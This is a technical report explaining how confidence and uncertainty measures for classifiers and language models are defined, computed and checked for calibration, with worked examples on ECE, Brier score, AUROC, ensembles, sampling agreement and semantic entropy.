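# Cheap confidence measures for the inputs and outputs of probabilistic models, and whether they are calibrated

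## What does it mean for a confidence measure to be calibrated?

A probabilistic model outputs probabilities instead of a bare answer. Most such models in everyday use give p(y|x), the probability of each possible output y for an input x. For example, an image classifier with a hundred classes computes one raw number (a logit) per class for a photograph. It then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all hundred exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. In the same way, a language model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Other models give p(x), the probability of the input itself under the distribution the model learned from its training data. Language models also do this, because the product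 of the next-token probabilities along a text is a probability for the whole text.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two practical reasons for reading numbers computed from a model as confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system should pass cases to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both uses need a number that rises and falls with the chance that the model is right. A confidence measure is any number computed from a model for that purpose, whatever its scale.

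### Output confidence and input familiarity

Output confidence measures how likely a particular answer is to be right. Examples are the classifier's 0.93 for "otter" and the "90% sure" that a language model writes after its reply. Input familiarity measures how much the input resembles the model's training data, regardless of the model's answer. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists two separate tasks that roughly match these two quantities. Selective prediction means withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, and out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs of a kind absent from the training data.

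A familiarity measure, such as a log-probability of −3,400 for an image or a distance of 12.7 to the nearest cluster of training examples, is not a probability of being right. Familiarity and correctness also don't always go together. A blurred photograph of a husky may resemble thousands of training images and still leave husky and malamute equally likely, while a pencil sketch of a cat may be far from every training photograph but be easy to classify. On its own, a familiarity measure can at best rank inputs. To get a probability from it, someone has to collect inputs with known answers, record the familiarity of each and whether the model got it right, and fit a curve that predicts the probability of being right from familiarity.

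### The definition

Output confidence often does look like a probability, and then one can ask whether it is an honest one. Guo and colleagues put it in terms of counts: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a confidence measure is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is right or wrong, so one outcome can't show that a confidence of 0.8 was mistaken. Calibration also depends on the inputs, so "this model is calibrated" always means "calibrated on this kind of data". For example, in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), nearly every method of estimating confidence was badly miscalibrated on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, while confidence followed accuracy much more closely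 on two broader sets of test questions, MMLU-Pro and BBH.

When a model has more than two possible answers, one must choose which probabilities to check. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, distinguish calibration for a particular class from calibration of the top answer only, and show that both reduce to the same yes-or-no problem once the event is fixed. The choice matters in some applications, such as a diagnostic system that Kumar, Liang and Ma imagine in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, which gives 50% to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer. A doctor cares whether the 10% is trustworthy, and top-answer calibration does not cover it. Most experiments on confidence still check the top answer, and for a language model that writes a single reply there is usually nothing else to check.

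Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of an old design (LeNet) with a 110-layer one (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. ResNet was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. This contradicted the view, common for some years, that modern networks are generally overconfident.

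### Three ways of scoring ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four of the answers at 0.9 are right, and two of the answers at 0.6 are right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

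ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In the example, the answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and the answers at 0.6 are right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The points for a calibrated measure would lie on the diagonal, but here both fall below it because the measure is overconfident.

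The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one; at 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared differences add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

The Brier score is useful because it is *proper*, meaning that nobody can improve their average score by giving a probability other than the true one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.8 receives an average penalty of 0.16, while a confidence of 1 receives 0.20.

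AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well the confidence measure ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half a win gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

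If every answer instead gets the same confidence, 0.6, the measure is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because six of the ten answers are right. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes it for language models.

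| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.09 and 0.06 | 0.525 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The third row divides the original scores by ten. This makes calibration much worse but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. So a measure can have good calibration or good AUROC without the other. The last row corrects the original scores to match the observed success rates, which fixes their scale and keeps their order. No correction of this kind could improve the AUROC of the constant score in the second row, because all its values are tied.

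The Brier score responds to both virtues, which explains a result in the table that may look odd: the miscalibrated scores in the first row beat the perfectly calibrated constant. A decomposition from weather forecasting, due to Allan Murphy in 1973, shows why:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is the score for always giving the overall success rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, here 0.025, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is how far the success rates of the groups spread around the overall rate, here 0.04. In the first row, miscalibration adds 0.025 to the uncertainty and separating better answers from worse ones subtracts 0.04, which gives a score of 0.225. For the constant, reliability and resolution are both zero, so its score is 0.24.

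### The same split in real models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a confidence measure that behaves much like the constant score. They tested Qwen2.5 language models on factual questions and mathematics, and compared the confidence that a model states in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On the 842 test questions that had every measure, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on about 28% of these questions, and stated confidence, after a calibration step, mostly stayed near that base rate; in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never went above 0.5. Giving 28% to every answer would have scored a Brier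 of about 0.20, so stated confidence was informative, but much less than its ECE suggests. The study covers one family of fairly small models, and the matched questions come from only 10 of its 30 combinations, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other models. But confidence scores from any model can have a low ECE and little resolution if they stay near the base rate.

A confidence measure can also rank answers fairly well while being badly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong AUROC but high ECE in models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Their confidence dropped towards zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level, so it exaggerated the differences in accuracy.

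Whether a confidence measure needs to be calibrated or only to rank answers well depends on its use. Someone who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a human reviewer needs only a ranking, so scores of 0.09 and 0.06 work as well as any other pair in the same order. Someone who has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of a review needs to know whether answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures only ranking, on the grounds that stated confidence is often mis-scaled and agreement among a few samples comes in coarse steps, so neither should be read as a probability. AUROC is a fair choice for comparing measures, but it leaves open whether anyone could act on the scores at face value.

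### Binned calibration error is itself an estimate

The ten answers were convenient because they had only two confidence values. Most output confidences are continuous. A classifier may give 0.8132 only once, and one answer isn't enough to work out the success rate at that confidence. ECE therefore needs bins, which cause their own problems. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", and Kängsepp and colleagues follow them.

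Researchers have no agreed way to draw the bins. Kängsepp and colleagues note that they usually use 10, 15 or 20, and that some give every bin the same width while others give every bin the same number of answers. The choice can change the result of a comparison. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads confidence off a model's internal states. On the same answers, the probe's ECE was clearly worse than that of stated confidence with 15 bins (0.050 against 0.037) but practically equal with 10 (0.034 against 0.033).

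When language models output their confidence as a number, they mostly use a few round values, which further complicates measuring calibration. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and found relative differences of up to about 13% between using 10 bins and using 20. The confidence values were mostly 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into the next bin.

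Wide bins can hide calibration error. Imagine a larger test in which half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 80% of the time. Both groups are off by 0.2, but in a single bin the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error. They also proved that for any set of bins and any model with a continuous output of the kind they consider, there are data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. To look for the effect in practice, they used an image classifier whose confidence they had already recalibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed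 that it was at least twice that.

Narrow bins, by contrast, bias ECE upwards, because each holds few answers and chance alone makes accuracy differ from confidence. If a perfectly calibrated measure assigns 0.8 to ten answers, seven might be right, or nine, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers at 0.8, it is about 0.01. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so these chance differences cannot cancel. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and repeatedly got a clearly positive ECE from samples of 200 answers. Gruber and Buettner show in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that the bias grows as the test set shrinks, and grows fastest for well-calibrated models, which are the ones whose low error somebody would want to confirm.

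*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes choosing the number of bins as a trade-off between these two errors. Once the bins are fine enough to reveal the miscalibration, the signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves it.

In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Many test sets in this field have fewer than 10,000 questions. If two measures differ in ECE by one or two hundredths on a few hundred questions, that is therefore weak evidence at best. The bias in ECE can also lead to wrong decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used the usual ECE to choose among three methods of repairing calibration for each of ten image classifiers, and its choice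 matched their best estimate of the right one in only three cases. A version of ECE that fills its bins equally, and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, matched in seven. They add that the bias may have affected the conclusions of earlier work, including that of Guo and colleagues.

Several groups have tried to avoid the histogram. Kängsepp and colleagues show that computing ECE amounts to fitting a rather crude curve to the test data, so one can choose the number of bins by cross-validation or fit a better curve. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the histogram with any classifier that takes the model's probabilities as its input. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) sort the answers by confidence and subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome. They then multiply the differences of each pair of neighbours and average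 the products. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so they normally have almost the same chance of being right. The random part of their differences therefore averages out, and what remains approximates the squared calibration gap. The method needs no bins, and its expected result never exceeds the true squared error.

Chatterjee and Barber also restate an impossibility result. If a model's confidences fill an interval around some value c, then for every method of estimating the squared calibration error there are data on which the method is off by about c(1 − c)/2 or more on average, however large the sample. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125. The bad cases are those in which the success rate changes sharply between neighbouring confidence values. They argue that ordinary classifiers rarely behave like this, which seems right, but it is an assumption about the model that no test set can confirm.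 The Brier score avoids this problem because it is a plain average over answers, but it mixes calibration with other aspects of performance. Reporting ECE, Brier score and AUROC together is probably the sensible minimum.

### Noise, ignorance and cost

Low confidence can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a wolf or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when the animal belongs to a species missing from the training photographs. More training data could remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

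Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the division between noise and ignorance is a modelling convention, not a fact about the data, because the same variation may fall on either side depending on the type of model and the features it receives. If a classifier is also given a second photograph from a better camera, some of the "irreducible" blur becomes something it can learn from. Calibration does not depend on the source of the uncertainty. Predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.5 are right half the time whether the uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance, and we cannot tell which from the confidence alone.

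Measures also differ in how much computation they need. This report counts computation in forward passes, each a single run of an input through the model. For text, it counts generated answers instead, even though the model runs once for every token. A cheap measure needs one forward pass or one generated answer, plus at most a small extra computation. Reading off the top softmax probability adds almost nothing. A small linear classifier on the model's internal states adds a few thousand multiplications, and a confidence stated in words adds a few tokens. By contrast, five separately trained models that vote on an image need five forward passes, and the sampled agreement that did so well for Ghosh and colleagues took about ten times as much computation as answering once.

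## What do the standard uncertainty estimates measure, and what do they cost?

The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose probability of heads, b, is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The coins differ over two tosses. The fair coin gives two heads with probability 1/4, while the unknown coin does so with probability 1/3, the average of b². Two heads are more likely with the unknown coin because its first toss gives information about b. After one head, the probability of another is 2/3 for the unknown coin and still 1/2 for the fair one. Over 1,000 tosses, the fair coin will almost always land heads between 450 and 550 times, while for the unknown coin every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely.

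The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty, while the unknown coin also has epistemic uncertainty. A classifier could output 0.5 in either case. Several standard estimates are meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by using more than one prediction for the same input.

### Disagreement between plausible models

Bayesian statistics has an exact recipe for this. Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights w, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian treatment instead gives every possible setting a probability p(w|D) in light of the training data D, called the posterior, and predicts with the average over all settings:

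p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

For the unknown coin, w is the bias and the average is 0.5. A modern network has millions or billions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation all estimate it, usually by averaging over a few plausible networks, called members.

Entropy then separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and ln 2, or 0.69, for an even split between two outcomes. For any set of members,

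entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement, which is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, counts as epistemic. Suppose one member assigns "heads" a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37. If both members assign 0.5, the total is again 0.69 but the disagreement is 0. For the unknown coin, averaging over all biases splits the 0.69 into 0.50 aleatoric and 0.19 epistemic.

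Gillis and Trappenberg recount the criticism that the split understates disagreement between members that are unsure. For example, if two members give the same one of two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they would choose opposite answers, yet their measured disagreement is only 0.02 nats. One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, over all pairs of members. It responds more strongly to differences but has no upper limit, so a single member that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the result.

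A more basic problem is that the aleatoric term includes ignorance shared by all the members. If no member has learned to recognise a certain animal and they all output 0.5, the calculation attributes all the uncertainty to noise.

### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace

A deep ensemble consists of the same network trained several times on the same data, starting from different random weights and usually with the data shuffled differently. Every member processes the input, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. The highest averaged probability can serve as output confidence, and the entropy calculation gives the disagreement between members. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more helps little. The usual explanation for why so few work well is that separate training runs end in separate "basins", regions of weight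 space where the network fits the training data about equally well but can behave differently on new inputs.

Deep ensembles have the best reputation among these methods, although Gillis and Trappenberg note that their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Ensembles estimate uncertainty from the differences between their members' predictions, and sharing weights to save compute can remove those differences. For example, BatchEnsemble keeps one set of weights and gives each member only a small multiplicative adjustment, and its members compute nearly the same function.

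Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets a random fraction of the network's internal units to zero at each training step, so that the units don't depend too heavily on one another. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network S times, with different units zeroed each time. The average of the S outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty.

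All these thinned-out networks are similar and lie in the same basin of the loss, so their predictions tend to differ too little, particularly on inputs far from the training data. Another difficulty is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout regularizes the network in training and how widely the outputs spread afterwards. Raising the rate at test time would normally increase the uncertainty estimate, even though what the network had learned would be unchanged.

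The Laplace approximation estimates which other weights would have fitted the data nearly as well. Imagine a network with a single weight, whose total training loss is lowest at w\*. Close to that point, the loss is roughly

L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ h (w − w\*)²

where h is the curvature. With the usual training losses, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so near w\* it is roughly a normal distribution with variance 1/h. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The flatter the valley, the less the data have pinned down the weight.

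For a network with n weights, the curvature is an n × n matrix (the Hessian), so a million weights give a trillion entries. Practitioners therefore often apply the method only to the last layer, after training. They either draw many sample last layers from the normal distribution or use a formula that adjusts the logits according to the variance. Either way, the rest of the network runs only once, so last-layer Laplace is a cheap measure by this report's definition. However, it treats everything the earlier layers compute as certain. If those layers map an unfamiliar object onto the features of a familiar one, the uncertainty estimate won't reflect that the object is unfamiliar.

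### Sampling several answers from one language model

Few groups can afford to train a large language model five times, so they usually ask one model the same question repeatedly instead. The answers vary if the software samples each token at random from the model's next-token probabilities. If seven out of ten sampled answers agree, the agreement is 0.7. This number can serve as output confidence, although with only ten samples its standard error is about 0.14.

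*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty methods by the source of the variation. The weights vary across an ensemble, whereas in repeated sampling they stay fixed and the variation comes from decoding, the step that turns next-token probabilities into text. With enough samples, agreement on an answer converges on the total probability that the model and its decoding settings assign to it. So if a model's weights strongly favour a wrong answer, that answer may come up ten times out of ten. An ensemble might expose the error, because another training run might have led to a different answer.

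Agreement also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at 2. At temperatures close to zero, nearly all samples agree, whatever the model has learned. An agreement of 0.9 therefore means little without the temperature, and agreement that is calibrated at one temperature may not be calibrated at another.

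Ou and colleagues describe variants that reword the question between samples, in addition to varying the random choice of tokens, so they also measure how sensitive the answer is to phrasing. SelfCheckGPT, another method in their survey, generates a main answer and checks whether it agrees with several sampled ones.

### Semantic entropy

Measuring agreement requires deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for multiple-choice letters and hard for sentences. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2. The entropy over the three strings is 1.03 nats. The first two strings mean the same thing, so the two distinct meanings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy over meanings is 0.50 nats, so about half of the entropy over strings came from differences in wording.

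Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, describe the usual procedure, which comes from Farquhar and colleagues:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Compare the answers with an entailment model, a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other.
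3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, after an adjustment for length because longer answers have lower probabilities. Then rescale the sums so that they total 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

A discrete version replaces step 3 with counting. If five of the ten answers are "Paris", three are "It is Paris" and two are "Lyon", the Paris group gets 0.8 and the Lyon group gets 0.2, and the entropy is again 0.50. This version also works when token probabilities are not available.

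The grouping becomes less useful as answers get longer, because long answers rarely entail each other in both directions. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reading questions, the rank correlation between answer length and the number of groups was 0.83. If ten answers fall into ten separate groups, the discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether the answers are nearly identical or unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replace the groups with scores for how similar each answer is to all the others, combined so that the closest matches count most. They prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure in which similarity depends only on group membership. They tested only single-sentence answers and left paragraphs for later work.

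Semantic entropy does not separate noise from ignorance either. When asked to name any city in France, even a model with perfect knowledge of French geography could spread its answers over dozens of meanings. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time gets a semantic entropy of zero. Like ensemble disagreement, semantic entropy is measured in nats, and converting it into a probability of being right takes a further calibration step.

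### What each estimate costs

The table compares the computational requirements for an ensemble of M members, dropout with S passes and n sampled answers. The figures in the first four rows follow Gillis and Trappenberg, and the figure for grouping answers in semantic entropy follows Nguyen and colleagues.

| Estimate | Training | Cost per input | Extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability of one model | 1 run | 1 forward pass | none |
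| Deep ensemble | M runs | M forward passes | M − 1 further copies of the network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run, with dropout | S forward passes | none |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run, plus computing the curvature | 1 forward pass and a small extra computation | none |
| Answer agreement | 1 run | n generations | none if answers are easy to match |
| Semantic entropy | 1 run | n generations and up to n(n − 1) entailment checks | an entailment model |

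With ten answers, semantic entropy needs at most 90 entailment checks, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs. These checks usually take much less compute than generating the answers, but their number grows with the square of the sample size.

The methods also differ in when they need extra compute. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and for each input. Sampling requires no extra training, which is much of its appeal for people who use somebody else's model, but answering each question takes several times as much compute.

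### Epistemic calibration

If researchers judge a cheap measure by how closely it matches an ensemble, the comparison is only as good as the ensemble. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test of such reference estimates called epistemic calibration. It applies to yes-or-no questions and to any method that produces a set or distribution of predictions for each input. Ordinary calibration asks whether the event happens 70% of the time when the averaged prediction is 0.7. Epistemic calibration asks the same thing separately for every pattern of member predictions Ψ:

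P(event happens | members' predictions = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Suppose an ensemble has two members. On half of the inputs both give 0.7, and on the other half one gives 0.9 and the other 0.5, so the average is always 0.7. If the event happens 80% of the time when the members agree and 60% of the time when they differ, it happens 70% of the time overall, and the averaged prediction is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The ensemble still fails the new test, because its average is off by 0.1 on each half.

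Hoarau shows that the definition has an equivalent form: the variance of the members' predictions must equal their average squared distance from the true frequency. In the half where the members give 0.9 and 0.5, the variance is 0.04. The true frequency is 0.6, so the average squared distance is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The gap of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 by which the averaged prediction is wrong. This is no coincidence, since for a true frequency r

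average squared distance from r = variance + (r − mean)²

Subtracting the variance always leaves the squared error of the mean. So the test is stricter than ordinary calibration about which inputs it groups together, but it does not check whether the variance has the right size. For example, five identical copies of one calibrated classifier pass, even though their variance is zero. If a model passes, one can therefore trust its averaged probability at any level of disagreement, but the disagreement may not measure how much the model has yet to learn.

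Hoarau also proves that if an ensemble is epistemically calibrated, its disagreement carries no information about the outcome beyond what the averaged prediction provides. For example, the two coins have very different spreads of plausible biases, but each lands heads on its first toss half the time. The averaged probability of such an ensemble would therefore be enough for anyone who wants only a confidence in one answer. The disagreement would matter only for other purposes, such as choosing which data to collect next. If disagreement helps to predict errors beyond what the average does, the ensemble isn't epistemically calibrated.

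To measure the error in practice, Hoarau clusters test inputs by all the members' predictions and averages the gap between squared distance and variance over the clusters. The main experiment turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into ten yes-or-no tasks such as "cat or not". Deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and last-layer Laplace all had errors of about 0.01 or less. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had errors of about 0.04. These errors look small partly because they are in squared units, where a constant gap of ten percentage points would be 0.01.

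The results also depended on how well a method's assumptions suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data made to suit such a boundary. On CIFAR-10, its error was 0.24 for trucks and close to zero for the other nine classes. The common neural-network estimates did reasonably well, but the tasks were easy and binary and the networks were small, so the results are weak evidence for using these estimates as a reference standard for language models.

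### Disagreement in larger language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, study how much of a language model's ignorance an ensemble can reveal. They start from the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. They treat the loss above this floor as epistemic uncertainty, an interpretation that they justify for calibrated models. It covers what a larger model could learn as well as what more data could teach. They then split it in two:

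average member loss − floor = (average member loss − loss of the pooled prediction) + (loss of the pooled prediction − floor)

The first bracket is the reduction in error from pooling the members' predictions. It is the "visible" part because it exists only where members disagree. The second bracket is the "invisible" part, the error that remains after pooling.

For example, let the true probability of some token be 0.5, treat all other tokens as one outcome, and let two ensemble members give the token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Their losses exceed the floor by 0.37 nats on average. Averaging their probabilities to 0.85 reduces this excess by only 0.03 nats, to 0.34. Both members badly overestimate the token's probability, but someone who looked only at their small disagreement would conclude that they had little left to learn here.

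Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts, disagreement and invisible error, in 72 comparisons of publicly available models on recent web text, mostly using a pool that averages log-probabilities. Disagreement fell slowly with model size N, roughly as N^−γ with γ between 0.118 and 0.200, and invisible error fell faster. For DataDecide models trained on the C4 web corpus, a family that differed only in random seeds, the fitted exponents were 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for invisible error. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 31% and invisible error by about 42%. Disagreement among larger models therefore captures less uncertainty in absolute terms but a larger share of the total.

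The growth in the share, unlike the decline in disagreement, depends on an estimate of the floor, and it is small for some plausible estimates. Ou and colleagues also found lower uncertainty estimates in larger models across the 21 methods they tested. So a low estimate from a large model is partly an effect of its size, and a threshold chosen on a small model may not suit a larger one.

In small character-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, disagreement changed little once training had passed about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This is surprising if disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which is usually defined as the part that more data would remove. Disagreement may partly reflect the randomness of training, but one family of small models is too little evidence to be sure.

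Ensembles did better at flagging individual cases. In the larger public models, disagreement between ensemble members was better than a single model's entropy, or a linear probe on its hidden states, at identifying the contexts where a model fell furthest short of a fixed reference model. The reference, usually a larger model, was used because the true next-token probabilities are unknown, so this comparison can't detect errors that the reference shares with the ensemble.

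Ensembles of language models are also hard to justify on accuracy alone. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave an ensemble and a single larger model the same budget, most ensembles still had the higher loss, although the difference generally narrowed with scale. The obvious way to save money is to train one model most of the way and then branch it into several copies that see the remaining data in different orders. In their character-level models, the share of disagreement lost by doing this was about

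0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445

Models that branched from a shared run halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs, and those that branched with a tenth of the training left disagreed about 82% less. With LoRA, which freezes a trained model and fits small additional matrices, pairs of versions disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as fully trained branches from the same starting point.

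Ravanbakhsh and colleagues raised disagreement at every model size by adding a training penalty that pushes the members apart. But the individual members got worse, which largely cancelled the gain from pooling them.

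## How much can be read from the probabilities of a single pass?

Ensembles and repeated sampling multiply the computation needed for every answer. The first forward pass already produces probabilities, and turning them into one number takes almost no extra computation. Dozens of formulas do this, each using some parts of the output and ignoring others.

### Four scores for a classifier

Let z₁, z₂ and so on be a classifier's logits for an input, and let p₁ and p₂ be its largest and second-largest softmax probabilities.

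| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | p₁ | how the other classes share the remainder |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | every class below second place |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | which class is the answer |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z) | how the classes share the total |

A high probability or margin indicates confidence, while a high entropy or energy indicates uncertainty.

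The first three scores can disagree about which of two predictions is more certain. Suppose a classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes for one photograph, and for another gives 0.5 to one class and 0.05 to each of ten others. The largest probability is 0.5 both times. The second prediction looks more certain by the margin, which rises from 0 to 0.45, but less certain by the entropy, which rises from 0.69 to 1.84 nats. If the probabilities are calibrated, both answers are right half the time, and only the largest probability reflects this. The margin and entropy also depend on the probabilities of other classes, which may help when the probabilities are not calibrated.

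The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an energy of −2.41. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −12.41. The level of the logits may indicate how familiar the input is, so researchers mostly use energy to detect unfamiliar inputs. Energy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right, because three equal logits of 1.31 also have an energy of −2.41, even though they give every class the same probability.

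### Scores for a written answer

A language model makes one such prediction for every token, so a score for a whole answer has to combine many probabilities. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The table lists the common ways of combining them. Its last column comes from *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which compared many scores on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model. *TRACE* averaged AUROC over four sets of questions: MLQA (multilingual reading questions), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

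| Score | How to compute it | Example | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | product of the token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.758 |
| Length-normalised probability | geometric mean of the token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.719 |
| Least likely token | smallest token probability | 0.5 | 0.717 |
| Mean token entropy | average entropy of the next-token predictions | 0.45 nats | 0.734 |
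| P(True) | probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right | – | 0.715 |

Software usually works with logarithms because the product of the token probabilities for a long answer is too small to store. The sequence log-probability in the example is −0.90, and dividing it by three tokens gives −0.30. Perplexity, another common form of the length-normalised score, is 1/0.74, or 1.35.

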